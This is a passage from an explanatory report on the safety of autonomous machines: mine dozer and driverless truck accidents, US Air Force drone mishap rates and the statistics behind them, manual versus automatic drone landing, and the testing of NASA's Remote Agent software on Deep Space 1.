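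A crewed 120-tonne excavator was working behind the slots, scraping loose rock from the steep pit wall. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the excavator operator and the dozer crew had discussed the afternoon's work after lunch, but not which slot each dozer was in. The excavator operator thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end, but one was still working in slot 16.

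At about 1:40 p.m. the excavator moved past the end of the windrow that separated it from the dozers and into slot 16. The dozer there was reversing for its next push. It hit the back of the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 meters sideways against the base of the wall, and kept driving into it to reach its programmed position. Then the dozer's tracks began to slip, and after five seconds the control system registered a fault and stopped the dozer, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

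During those 14 seconds, the only person who could have stopped the dozer quickly was looking at another dozer that had stopped pushing, which the trainee was trying to fix. The main screen showed four camera views of the selected dozer and only two small views of each of the others. The excavator operator tried to radio the trailer but could not get through because others were talking. A call on another channel succeeded only after the dozer had stopped. The operator was uninjured but trapped because the collision had damaged the ladder.

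The dozer had no sensor that could detect the excavator. It stopped only because its programmers had included a check on whether it was moving as expected. The check's five-second delay, which resembles the counters in JPL's fault monitors, was a small part of the 14 seconds because the dozer had to lose traction before the check could begin. Unlike the haul trucks in exception mode, the dozer could not restart after stopping until an operator selected it and started it again.

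Several safeguards were missing or ineffective. The excavator did not have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other tracking system. Both virtual fences enclosed the whole work area, so they could not separate machines inside it. A camera covering the area was not in use, although the mine's procedures required it. The windrow was an unreliable barrier because the dozers moved so often. The mine had considered collision avoidance for the excavator in its risk assessment but decided it was not reasonably practicable.

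After the accident, the mine installed it. A dozer now stops automatically if it comes within 20 meters of the excavator, and workers in the area carry a device that stops every dozer within 400 meters. An independent facilitator led the analysis of causes, but the mine had started it and had people on the investigation team, so the mine's own judgment may have influenced the findings. Even so, the report criticizes the mine's earlier decision. The regulator commented that mines should ask "why not?" about an additional control instead of why they need it, since the absence of past accidents does not show that the existing controls are adequate.

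### When every component works

Williams described the software behind the Global Hawk's taxi accident as performing as designed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick make the same point about two of the Western Australian incidents, the December 2019 near miss and one in October 2018. In the 2018 incident, a driverless truck stopped on a ramp and the mine created a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker arrived, started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of an overtaking driverless truck.

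The overtaking truck could not avoid the collision because the restarted truck, whose site-awareness system needed some time after start-up, had not yet begun to broadcast its position. The worker had no indication of the delay and could not see the truck approaching from behind. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that all components "functioned as intended".

A designer might answer that a site-awareness system is defective if it lets a truck drive before it can report the truck's position. Whether to call this a defect is partly a question of words, but it affects how mines look for hazards. Analysts commonly ask what happens if each part of a system fails. That question would not have revealed the hazard in the October 2018 accident, because the site-awareness system did not fail. An analyst would have had to ask what happens if someone drives the truck during start-up.

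Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend adding methods that examine interactions, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for situations where a correct command or action becomes unsafe. The evidence that these methods work better is modest. Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarize a comparison by Hassall and colleagues, who tried two traditional and two newer methods on automated mining equipment. All four identified hazards, and each had strengths and weaknesses, so the researchers suggested combining them.

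Mine staff told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that they put considerable effort into testing software updates before installing them, partly because manufacturers gave them little information about what had changed. Such tests can catch new software errors but are less likely to reveal what a worker on a ramp will do in the seconds before a truck appears on other vehicles' screens.

### Regulators in 2025 and 2026

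The New South Wales Resources Regulator has since hardened its position on collision avoidance. Its *Fact sheet* (2025) on collisions between autonomous and crewed equipment lists proximity detection and collision avoidance among the critical controls, and the regulator tells mine operators to treat the guidance as a minimum. Wilpinjong's managers had rejected this kind of control six years earlier. The fact sheet is only guidance, and it doesn't show how many mines have followed it.

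*Traffic management and vehicle interaction*, from a December 2025 bulletin by Western Australia's WorkSafe Mines Safety, lists interactions between vehicles, equipment and pedestrians as leading factors in incidents that could have killed someone. It does not mention driverless trucks, and its examples include pickups and road trains driven by people. Much of the danger in the 18 permission-line incidents therefore comes from mixed traffic on mine roads, which mines had to manage before they automated any trucks.

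Most public information about these accidents comes from Australia, but fleets are growing elsewhere. The Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 autonomous vehicles in about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China, according to *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026). There were fewer autonomous haul trucks than that worldwide in 2022.

A driverless truck at Chile's Centinela mine left the road and fell down a drop on the morning of 12 November 2026, injuring nobody. The mining regulator, Sernageomin, confirmed the accident. Diario El Zonda's *Un camión sin conductor cayó en una mina de Antofagasta* reports that the truck had lost communication with the control system beforehand, but that investigators had not established that this caused the fall. Diario Huarpe's *Camión autónomo cayó en una mina de Chile tras perder señal* adds that a remote operator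 could no longer steer or brake the truck. That detail is unconfirmed and fits poorly with how such trucks work, since they steer themselves and should stop if the connection fails. Stopping on a slope or near an edge could have made the truck slide, as at Jimblebar, but a mechanical fault is also possible.

Sernageomin may not have the staff to find out. In October 2026, Diario Financiero's *Sesión especial de Comisión de Minería* reported that the regulator had told members of parliament it could not investigate every potentially fatal accident. In the Antofagasta region, where Centinela is, it had nine inspectors for about 1,700 mining installations. The inspectors also handled complaints, routine inspections and penalties. Three fatal mining accidents had already occurred in the region that year.

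## How drone loss rates fell as flying hours grew

The US Air Force publishes how many hours its drones fly and how many serious accidents they have, so anyone can calculate how often the drones crash and how that rate has changed since the 1990s.

### How to calculate a mishap rate

The calculation is a division, scaled up to give convenient numbers:

rate = (accidents / flight hours) × 100,000

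The Air Force's table for the Predator gives lifetime averages of 5.58 Class A mishaps and 86,627 flight hours a year, or about 6.4 mishaps per 100,000 hours. At that rate, a single Predator flying continuously would have a serious accident about every 21 months. Most of the record for AI agents is a list of accidents without the operating hours needed to calculate such a rate.

A lifetime crash rate counts every flying hour equally, so it can differ greatly from the average of the yearly rates. Suppose a type of drone crashes once in 2,000 hours in its first year and six times in 148,000 hours in a later year. The yearly rates are 50 and about 4 crashes per 100,000 hours, which average 27. The lifetime rate is seven crashes in 150,000 hours, or 4.7 per 100,000.

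*Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) notes that the Air Force's accident count leaves out losses to enemy action, so MQ-9 Reapers that militias have shot down in the Middle East do not affect the rate. The count for a given year can also change later. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* reports that Air Force drones had 13 Class A flight mishaps in fiscal year 2011 (October 2010 to September 2011), a rate of 3.83. Tables from 2022 add up to 15 for the same year, which would make the rate about 4.4.

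### The Predator's record

The Predator had flown only 17,476 hours by the start of fiscal 2001, about five years after the Air Force began using it. The fleet lost few aircraft in these years, but its rate was high because, with so few hours, each crash added 5.7 per 100,000 flight hours.

Over the next five years, Predators flew another 123,259 hours, and the Air Force lost 14.2 aircraft per 100,000 hours, according to figures from Tvaryanas and Thompson that Jaussi and Hoffmann quote. That is 17 or 18 aircraft. The rate fell to about 3 or 4 by the late 2000s, according to The Strategist's *Mayday*, an Australian analysis of the Air Force data. The number of Predators lost each year still rose because they were flying far more, with annual hours nearly doubling from 79,000 in 2007 to 148,000 in 2008. At the earlier rate, the Air Force would have lost about 21 aircraft in 148,000 hours,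 compared with four to six at the later rate.

Between 1997 and 2015, the Predator had 122 Class A mishaps, which destroyed 105 aircraft. The lifetime rate of 6.4 per 100,000 flight hours averages a dangerous early period with a much safer later one, so it understates the risk of a flight in 2002 and overstates the risk of one in 2010.

The Navy's Pioneer, an older and smaller drone, had a higher accident rate than either the Predator or the Army's Hunter. In 2003 a Pentagon reliability study concluded that drones would have to improve 10- to 100-fold to match crewed aircraft. Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon official who described its findings to Norris, blamed a drive to make drones cheap. "We have cut corners and that has reduced reliability," he said.

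### What a handful of crashes can establish

Early rates are unreliable because they depend on so few accidents. A new drone that crashes four times in its first 10,000 hours has a rate of 40 per 100,000 hours, but a much safer or much more dangerous drone could also have crashed four times by chance.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k accidents in a period that would produce m on average:

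P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

If the drone's true crash rate were 102 per 100,000 hours, it would average 10.2 crashes in 10,000 hours, and the formula gives only a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. If the true rate were 11, it would average 1.1 crashes, and the chance of four or more would also be about 2.5%. The range from 11 to 102 is called a 95% confidence interval. So a drone with four crashes in 10,000 hours could be about as safe as the early Predator or seven times as dangerous.

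More flying hours narrow the uncertainty in the crash rate. With 40 crashes in 100,000 hours, the estimated rate is still 40 per 100,000 hours, but the interval runs from about 29 to 54.

A short record without crashes is also weak evidence of a low crash rate. If a drone flies 10,000 hours without a crash, its true rate could still be as high as about 30 per 100,000 hours. At that rate, it would average three crashes in 10,000 hours but still have about a 5% chance of none. The Strategist suggests that no Reapers crashed at first because the Air Force had solved the basic problems on the Predator. That may be true, but the early record is weak evidence for it. Reapers had about 11.5 Class A mishaps in their first 100,000 hours, and at that rate they would have had a better than even chance of flying their first 5,000 hours without one.

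In a well-known comparison, Tvaryanas and Thompson set the Predator's 14.2 losses per 100,000 hours against 3.0 for the U-2, a crewed spy plane. The U-2 flew only 64,668 hours in the five years compared, so its rate represents about two lost aircraft and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 11. The Predator's losses are consistent with a rate of about 8 to 23. The Predator was very probably more dangerous, but these data are too sparse to tell whether it was twice or twenty times as dangerous.

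The Poisson formula also understates the uncertainty because it assumes that accidents are independent and occur at a constant rate. Accidents in a new type of drone meet neither condition, since a defect shared by the whole fleet can cause several crashes before engineers find it.

### The Reaper and crewed aircraft at the same age

Jaussi and Hoffmann also object to the U-2 comparison because the Predator had flown far fewer hours. By 2005 it had flown 140,735 hours, compared with 452,097 for the U-2 and more than 4 million for the A-10, a ground-attack plane in the same comparison. Aircraft types usually have the most trouble when they are new, so Jaussi and Hoffmann compared types at equal numbers of accumulated hours. They used the Reaper instead of the Predator because the Reaper, like the crewed aircraft, has a turbine engine.

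The table gives Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, counted from each type's first flight hour to the number of hours shown. The F-15, F-16 and F-22 are fighters, and the B-1 is a bomber. A dash means Jaussi and Hoffmann made no comparison at that point.

| Hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
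| 150,000 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 337,500 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 | – |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
| 759,375 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 | – | – | – |
| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

Jaussi and Hoffmann found a statistically significant difference only between the Reaper and the F-16, which had a higher rate. They used a chi-square test, which they describe as a way to quantify the comparison without drawing statistical conclusions. The test is a poor fit for these data because it requires separate counts, and each rate in the table includes all the accidents counted in the rates above it. The test statistic also depends on the unit, so a rate per 150,000 hours gives a larger value than the same rate per 100,000 hours.

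A simpler check supports the main finding. Multiplying the rates by the hours gives about 40 accidents for the Reaper after 1.14 million hours, 44 or 45 each for the F-15 and the A-10, and 77 for the F-16. Two counts near 40 typically differ by about 9 through chance, so the Reaper's count is indistinguishable from those of the F-15 and A-10. The gap of 37 between the Reaper and the F-16 is more than three times what chance typically produces.

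The comparison still somewhat favors the Reaper because the F-15, F-16 and A-10 had all flown a million hours by the mid-1980s, when the Air Force as a whole had more accidents. The F-22 is a fairer match because it reached 100,000 hours in fiscal 2011, a year after the Reaper. By 225,000 hours, the Reaper had had about 14 accidents and the F-22 about 13. But fighters do more dangerous flying than a drone that circles for hours, so similar rates don't mean the drone was equally well built or operated.

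Matching aircraft by accumulated hours shows only whether the Air Force learned to operate drones about as fast as it had learned to operate crewed aircraft, and for the Reaper it did. For someone living under a flight path in 2005, the relevant figure was the Predator's rate of 14.2, however new the aircraft was.

### When the Reaper stopped improving

The Reaper rates in the table are cumulative, so each one includes the bad first 100,000 hours. Spreading those early accidents over more flying lowers the average even if the aircraft gets no safer after that, so the fall at every step does not show steady improvement.

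Nearly all the improvement in the Reaper's accident rate came in roughly the first 100,000 flying hours. Reapers had 11 or 12 Class A mishaps in their first 100,000 hours and about 29 in the next 1.04 million, or about 2.8 per 100,000 hours. The rate was about 2.3 between 100,000 and 506,250 hours and about 3.0 after that, but the small rise could be chance. The figures are rough because Jaussi and Hoffmann had to estimate values between yearly totals.

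Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) describes a similar pattern for the service's three main drones, the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk. Each had a high mishap rate at first, which fell sharply as operators gained practice and then leveled out. Across all Air Force drones, the rate was 3.83 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2011 and, after much more flying, 3.58 in fiscal 2016.

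### Explanations for the fall

Some of the possible explanations can be tested against the published figures.

The Air Force changed which accidents it counted as Class A mishaps. The Air Force Safety Center (2003) put the cost threshold at $1 million, and it rose to $2 million around 2010 and later to $2.5 million. If the threshold rises only as fast as repair costs, the definition stays much the same, but a faster rise removes accidents from the count.

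Increases in the Class A cost threshold cannot explain the Predator's improvement. The loss of an aircraft counts as a Class A mishap whatever it costs, and losses per 100,000 hours fell from 14.2 to 3 or 4 before the first increase. The threshold may matter more for the Reaper, which is more expensive to repair. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) gives averages of 7.2 Class A mishaps and nearly 4.6 destroyed Reapers a year for fiscal 2015 to 2021. The Air Force's table gives about 5.4 mishaps a year, so between 15% and 36% of the Reaper's mishaps did not destroy the aircraft, and whether these counted as Class A could depend on the threshold. That share is too small to explain the fall in the rate from 11.5 to 2.8, but large enough to hide a modest rise after 2010.

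Air Force officers have also defended the Predator by pointing to how much it flew. Its flying hours explain why drone crashes were so often in the news, but they don't explain a high mishap rate, because the rate already accounts for hours flown. A commander named Montgomery, whose own figure for the Predator was a rate of 6.6, told reporters it was "unfair" to say the aircraft had a comparatively high mishap rate, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. He said an average F-16 wing flew about 15,000 hours a year in combat, while his Predators flew about ten times as many. If both fleets had 4 accidents per 100,000 hours, the F-16 wing would have 0.6 accidents a year and the Predators 6.

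He also said that the Predator's rate was falling faster than the F-16's had. However, a rate that starts very high has more room to fall.

Heavy flying could still lower the rate itself. Crews get more practice, and long flights spread the risk of take-off and landing over more hours. If 1 landing in 10,000 ended in a serious accident, a fleet flying for 20 hours at a time would make 5,000 landings in 100,000 hours and have half an accident on average. With two-hour flights, it would make 50,000 landings and have five. If Predator flights grew longer as missions moved further from base, part of the improvement could have come from longer flights rather than better machines or crews. The published tables give hours but not landings, so this cannot be checked from them.

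The remaining explanations are better aircraft, better training and accumulated experience. The Air Force Safety Center credits "fine-tuned pilot training" and design changes, and says the Reaper and Global Hawk have redundant systems similar to those of crewed aircraft. The Strategist credits reliability and experienced operators. All of these probably helped, but they improved over the same years, so the falling loss rate alone does not show how much each contributed.

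Researchers who sorted the Predator's early crashes by cause disagreed about how many were mechanical, so there is no agreed baseline for measuring how far mechanical crashes or crew errors per flying hour later fell. Comparing the two declines should help show whether hardware fixes or better training did more to reduce losses.

Studies disagree widely on how often human error contributes to drone mishaps. The Pentagon's 2003 study found it in 17% of mishaps, Adams (2005) reports, while others put it between 34% and 51%. An Air Force study of 221 accidents across the services from 1994 to 2003 found human factors in 60.2%. The studies covered different aircraft and used different definitions. Because these early estimates differ so much, nobody can reliably say how much of the later improvement came from the machines and how much from the crews.

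The Air Force had flown Predators for about a decade when the Reaper entered service in 2007. The Reaper had about 13 Class A mishaps in its first 150,000 hours, while the Predator had lost at least 17 aircraft in its first 141,000. Redundant systems, experienced crews or both could explain the Reaper's better start, although the difference is small enough to be partly luck. The Reaper still had about four times as many accidents per hour in its first 100,000 hours as it did later, so the Air Force had to learn some things again for the new aircraft.

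The way the Air Force bought the Predator may explain why its early record was so bad. The service first acquired it as a technology demonstration. Jaussi and Hoffmann cite research finding that the rush affected the design of the control stations, the manuals and the first training programs. Combat demand also led the military to order large numbers of the aircraft while they were still in test configurations. Part of the later improvement therefore came from work that a slower program would have done before the aircraft entered service.

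### The latest rates

The Air Force first reported a fiscal 2023 rate of 2.91 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flying hours for its drones, compared with about 1.18 for its crewed aircraft, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The drone rate was the highest since 2016. By December 2024, an Air Force summary had raised it to 3.40. That is about one-sixth higher, which a single reclassified crash could explain if the first count was six. Both figures are close to the 2011 drone rate.

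Most newer figures count mishaps without giving flying hours. The Air Force's public data for the Reaper end in 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which reports three Class A drone mishaps in the ten months to 5 August 2025. That is a lower rate than the 5.4 a year in the Air Force's Reaper table, but even at a steady 5.4 a year, the chance of three or fewer in ten months would be about one in three. The drones may also have flown less.

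In 2025 the Air Force had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade, counting both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Preliminary data to late May 2026 show 11 mishaps and the lowest rate of the decade so far. In the same months the Air Force had 14 aircraft destroyed, a number the magazine links to the war in Iran. The mishap rate excludes any aircraft brought down by enemy fire.

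## Accident rates with and without a person at the controls

The researchers and companies that have compared crewed and driverless haul trucks used records from mines that also differed or changed in other ways. A fair test of whether removing the driver makes a truck safer would run both kinds on the same roads in the same months, under the same traffic rules.

### Jimblebar's falling incident rate

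At BHP's Jimblebar mine, truck incidents fell 91%, from 589 per million truck hours in financial year 2014 to 51 in financial year 2018. Driverless trucks arrived during those years, and BHP's *Celebrating 10 years of Jimblebar* (2023) dates the end of the rollout to 2017. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report the fall, and the University of Queensland white paper cites it as an example of lower collision risk. But the rate covers all truck incidents, including sore backs and damaged fuel hoses.

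The yearly rates also combine crewed and driverless trucks. When Pascoe and colleagues separated them, the gap was much smaller. Crewed trucks had 968 incidents per million hours (566 incidents) and driverless trucks had 866 (432 incidents), a rate about 11% lower. If the two kinds of truck were equally safe, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in twelve.

The yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but the average for the whole period was 921. An average over several years cannot be higher than the worst year, so the yearly rates and the averages must be based on different hours or incidents.

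The final year's rate of 51 looks the least reliable. The averages imply about 1.08 million truck hours in total, so even if the trucks had driven all of them in the final year, that rate would mean no more than 55 incidents. Yet Pascoe and colleagues describe driverless incidents as increasing year on year. If so, at least 87 of the 432 incidents happened in the last of the five years. Missing incident reports for the final year could explain the drop. The paper describes the period as four years, although financial years 2014 to 2018 make five, but it does not mention an incomplete year. Without the final year, the rate rose by almost half before falling to 540, only 8% below its starting value of 589.

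Jimblebar also opened in 2013, the study's first year, so incidents might have become rarer anyway as the staff gained experience. The crewed trucks probably drove most of their hours early in the period and the driverless trucks most of theirs later, so comparing them partly means comparing a new mine with an established one.

### Different incidents, counted differently

The kinds of incident changed more clearly than the total. Dividing the counts by the rates gives about 585,000 crewed and 499,000 driverless truck hours, which can be used to calculate a rate for each kind. The table's road conditions row overlaps with the others because Pascoe and colleagues recorded the hazard behind an incident separately from its type.

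| Incident | Crewed trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 968 | 432 | 866 |
| Injury | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 33 | 66 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck left its assigned lane | – | – | 190 | 381 |
| Control system detected a possible collision | – | – | 135 | 271 |
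| Incident linked to road conditions | 32 | 55 | 116 | 233 |

The fall in injuries is the strongest result. Drivers had mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, from rough roads, long hours of sitting and heavy loads dropping into the tray. Those injuries almost necessarily disappear when nobody is in the cab. The three remaining injuries happened to people working on the trucks, including a technician who put a hand into a spinning lidar unit that looked stationary. Incidents in which one truck failed to give way to another also stopped, because the control system assigns each truck its own stretch of road.

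Incidents linked to road conditions, however, were about four times as frequent per hour with driverless trucks, which cannot detect that a road is wet. Early on, the speed zones that staff set to slow the trucks also caused slides. A truck reaching a 20 km/h zone would immediately brake from 60 km/h and could leave its lane if the road was wet.

Part of that fourfold difference may come from how the mine learned of incidents. The control system detects when a driverless truck leaves its lane, whereas a driver who slides and recovers may not report it. Lane departures and detections of possible collisions make up 75% of the driverless incidents, and neither category exists for crewed trucks. Without them, the driverless rate would be about 214 per million hours, 78% below the crewed rate instead of 11%. But excluding them would understate the driverless risk, because trucks that slid out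 of their lanes have hit other trucks. The result therefore depends more on which incidents are counted than on chance.

When Pascoe and colleagues searched the company's database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some truck incidents they knew about. Staff had filed a significant portion of the driverless incidents as "financial" instead. This is understandable when nobody is in the cab to be hurt, but a report that counted only incidents filed under health and safety would make driverless trucks look safer than they were.

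### BHP's and Rio Tinto's comparisons between mines

BHP's *Western Australia Iron Ore update* (2022) gives a higher estimate of the benefit. In it, Brandon Craig, who ran the company's iron ore business in Western Australia, said that driverless trucks at Jimblebar had "resulted in 75% fewer collision incidents than at our non-autonomous mines". The table's rate for contact with another machine is about 71% lower for driverless trucks, so the 75% figure is plausible. But the statement does not define a collision or give the number of collisions and hours behind the figure, and it is unclear whether incidents filed as financial are included.

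It also compares different mines, and BHP was changing the crewed ones too. In the same passage, reproduced by International Mining, Craig credits a program to prevent collisions between mobile machines and says that BHP's safety indicators had improved greatly over five years. If the program was further along at some mines than at others, it could have widened or narrowed the gap.

Rio Tinto's comparison shows the largest difference. Its sites with driverless trucks had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its crewed sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who report the figures, caution that the sites may differ in other ways. About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites use driverless trucks, and most of those are in Australia, so the comparison may partly be between countries with different ores, roads and reporting habits.

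At 0.27 near misses per million hours, a fleet of 200 trucks working 6,000 hours each a year would have one about every three years. That rate could be based on very few events, but even if there were only three, the true rate would probably be below 0.8 per million hours, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A difference in how near misses were defined is harder to rule out. Jimblebar's control system detected about 271 possible collisions per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate for driverless trucks. The mines are unlikely to differ that much, so Rio Tinto must have counted only much more serious events. Someone has to decide which events are serious enough to count, and may judge them differently at a driverless site, where the truck often stops by itself, than at a crewed one.

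Near-miss counts are also a poor measure of safety. Margetts (2023), speaking for the New South Wales regulator at the forum where Rio Tinto presented its figures, said near misses were "significantly under-reported" to mine operators in every part of the industry. NSW Resources Regulator's *Vehicle interaction controls in NSW mines* (2023) found no meaningful yearly reduction in vehicle incidents and attributed this partly to more reporting of near misses, so a count can stay high while a mine becomes safer.

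Under-reporting at crewed mines could make driverless trucks look worse than they are. The driver who cut in front of a braking driverless truck in January 2018 never reported it, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings. At a crewed mine, both drivers could have kept quiet. If that is common, the true gap between Rio Tinto's sites is wider than tenfold. But if staff at driverless sites treat most automatic stops as routine and so don't report them, the gap is narrower.

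### Landing a drone by hand or by computer

The US military had a similar argument about landings. The Air Force used trained pilots to land its Predators by remote control, while the Army was buying its own version, the Sky Warrior (later the Gray Eagle), which could land itself. In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of acquisition, criticized the Air Force for not paying for automatic landing. According to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009), Young said that the Air Force had lost a third of its Predators, and that a significant fraction of the losses were due to the ground control station or the pilots.

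Young's staff later issued corrected figures, which DIY Drones reproduces. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, 36% of them because of human error. Automatic landing could therefore have saved at most about 23 aircraft by removing pilots' mistakes. The real number would be lower, because crews also make mistakes far from a runway. The figures do not include either service's accidents per landing, which is the rate needed to settle the argument.

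Williams's counts from 2004 give a rough idea of what share of accidents happened at landing, though not for the Predator. Errors in landing by hand account for 19% of the Pioneer's accidents, and failures of the automated landing system account for 25% of the Shadow's. The Shadow's figure is based on only 24 accidents, so its long-run share could be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. These shares also don't measure how often landings go wrong. If the Shadow had fewer accidents of other kinds, landing accidents could make up more of its total even if each landing were safer.

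The Air Force's defenders had a better argument than tradition for having pilots land its drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that no automatic landing system was available for the Predator, and that the Global Hawk's system was too heavy for it. The magazine also listed the signal delay for pilots in the United States as a leading contributor to landing mishaps. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so a pilot sees the effect of a correction at least half a second late. This delay makes it easy to overcorrect close to the ground.

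The Air Force reduced this problem by stationing landing crews near the runway, as at Kandahar in Afghanistan, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). Part of what Young blamed on human pilots was therefore due to their distance from the aircraft, which the Air Force could shorten without automation. Pilots at Kandahar also had trouble with strong winds, which would make their landings look worse than those of an Army unit flying somewhere calmer.

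The Army's system was unproven when Young praised it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missed Opportunity or Just OBE?*, the Army still considered the technology immature shortly before production was due to begin. Later figures come from the manufacturer, General Atomics. *Gray Eagle UAS Completes 10,000 Automated Takeoffs and Landings* (Rees, 2012) reports that the system reached that total on 2 June 2012 and had landed in a 26-knot crosswind. The total was 20,000 by 25 September 2013, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2013).

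These totals count only successes, and the announcements do not give the number of failures. With no failures in 20,000 attempts, the true failure rate would probably be below 1 in 6,700, but there could have been five failures or fifty.

Comparing the two services' overall accident rates would not isolate the effect of automatic landing either, because backup equipment may also affect those rates. The U.S. Army's *Gray Eagle Armed Persistence* describes an aircraft with three sets of flight electronics, which protect it in every phase of flight if one set fails. Automation also did not end human error. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that mishap rates for the Shadow and the Gray Eagle rose in fiscal 2019 to 2021. Equipment failures still caused most of the mishaps, but those involving human error increased significantly.

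### The people who keep the trucks within their limits

Companies that introduced driverless trucks rebuilt their traffic systems at the same time, from the road maps to the screens in crewed vehicles. A mine could do much of this and keep its drivers. Suppose that these measures prevent a share a of collisions, and that removing drivers prevents a share b of the rest. The fraction of collisions that remains is

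(1 − a) × (1 − b).

If a driverless mine's other measures prevent half of collisions and removing drivers prevents half of the rest, a quarter remain, which matches BHP's 75% reduction. The result would be the same if the other measures prevented 75% and removing drivers prevented none. Comparing a driverless mine with a crewed one that lacks the other measures can't distinguish these cases.

The trucks also depend on people to keep the virtual model of the mine correct. Pascoe (2023) lists the work that remained after automation, including building this model, clearing objects that the trucks had detected and calling trucks in to be loaded. Mistakes in this work caused incidents at Jimblebar. Driverless trucks entered closed areas that workers in light vehicles had forgotten to lock electronically. Other trucks reversed over banks of earth that nobody had surveyed into the model, after staff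 overrode the trucks' detection of an obstacle.

The low accident rates come from trucks working inside a prepared operating envelope, with staff who maintain it and a control room that is always open. MINE Magazine reports that Rio Tinto's operations center near Perth Airport runs 24 hours a day. Within those limits, there is strong evidence that automation prevents injuries and good evidence that it prevents collisions, though the companies' figures probably overstate the reduction in collisions. The mines did not try the trucks on unmapped roads or with the control room empty, so the rates cannot be extended to those conditions.

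Roy Hill, another iron ore mine in Western Australia, may now allow a better comparison. It finished converting all 78 of its trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, according to MINE Magazine. Roy Hill was already an established mine, so its records would not mix the effect of automation with the problems of a mine's first years, as Jimblebar's do. They would still mix the effect of removing the drivers with that of the new traffic rules, unless the company introduced the rules well before the first truck ran without a driver.

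## Testing autonomy before use and the Remote Agent experiment

People chose a driverless mine's roads, Cassini's safe mode and a Predator's emergency route in advance, and could test each one before relying on it. Testing is harder when software writes its own plan, because engineers cannot rehearse a plan before it exists. NASA faced this problem in the 1990s with Remote Agent, the AI software that controlled its Deep Space 1 probe for parts of one week in May 1999. Remote Agent's engineers published how many tests they ran and how many fixes they turned down. A separate NASA group later explained how the fault that stopped the software in flight had survived the testing.

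### Goals instead of commands

Remote Agent's operators sent it goals instead of the usual command sequence. The flight used only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day taking the pictures and doing the calculations needed for navigation, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main components that turned these goals into commands.

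The planner searched for a schedule that met the goals without breaking any rule in its model of the spacecraft, such as the rule that the camera must point at an asteroid to photograph it. When it reached a dead end, it went back and tried another branch. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands, running several activities at once and checking that the commands took effect. The diagnosis component, called Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware to work out what had failed, and recommended a repair. If no repair worked, the executive put the spacecraft in a safe condition and requested a new plan.

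The designers also let either the ground team or Deep Space 1's ordinary fault protection switch Remote Agent off completely with a single command. The engineers set Remote Agent's fault limits slightly lower than those of fault protection, so that Remote Agent could try to repair a fault first. If the fault persisted, fault protection would shut Remote Agent down and deal with the fault itself.

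The off switch also narrowed what the engineers had to test for safety. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues reasoned in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that only two dangers remained. Remote Agent might use too much memory, computing time or radio capacity, or it might send an improper command. They tested the first by running a script that deliberately used up those resources. For the second, specialists in each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from the planned scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

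### Eighteen months of testing

Tests on the equipment most like the spacecraft were slow because it ran in real time and other teams needed it too. The engineers once managed only ten tests in four weeks. They ran most tests on ordinary computers with simple simulators, which could skip idle periods and finish a six-day scenario in under an hour. The table uses figures from Bernard and colleagues.

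| Test platform | Likeness to the spacecraft | Processor speed compared with the spacecraft's | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Lowest | 35 times | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| "Babybed" | Very low | 7 times | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| "Papabed" | Medium | Same | 10, run once |
| "Hotbench" | High | Same | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | High | Same | 2, on the final release |

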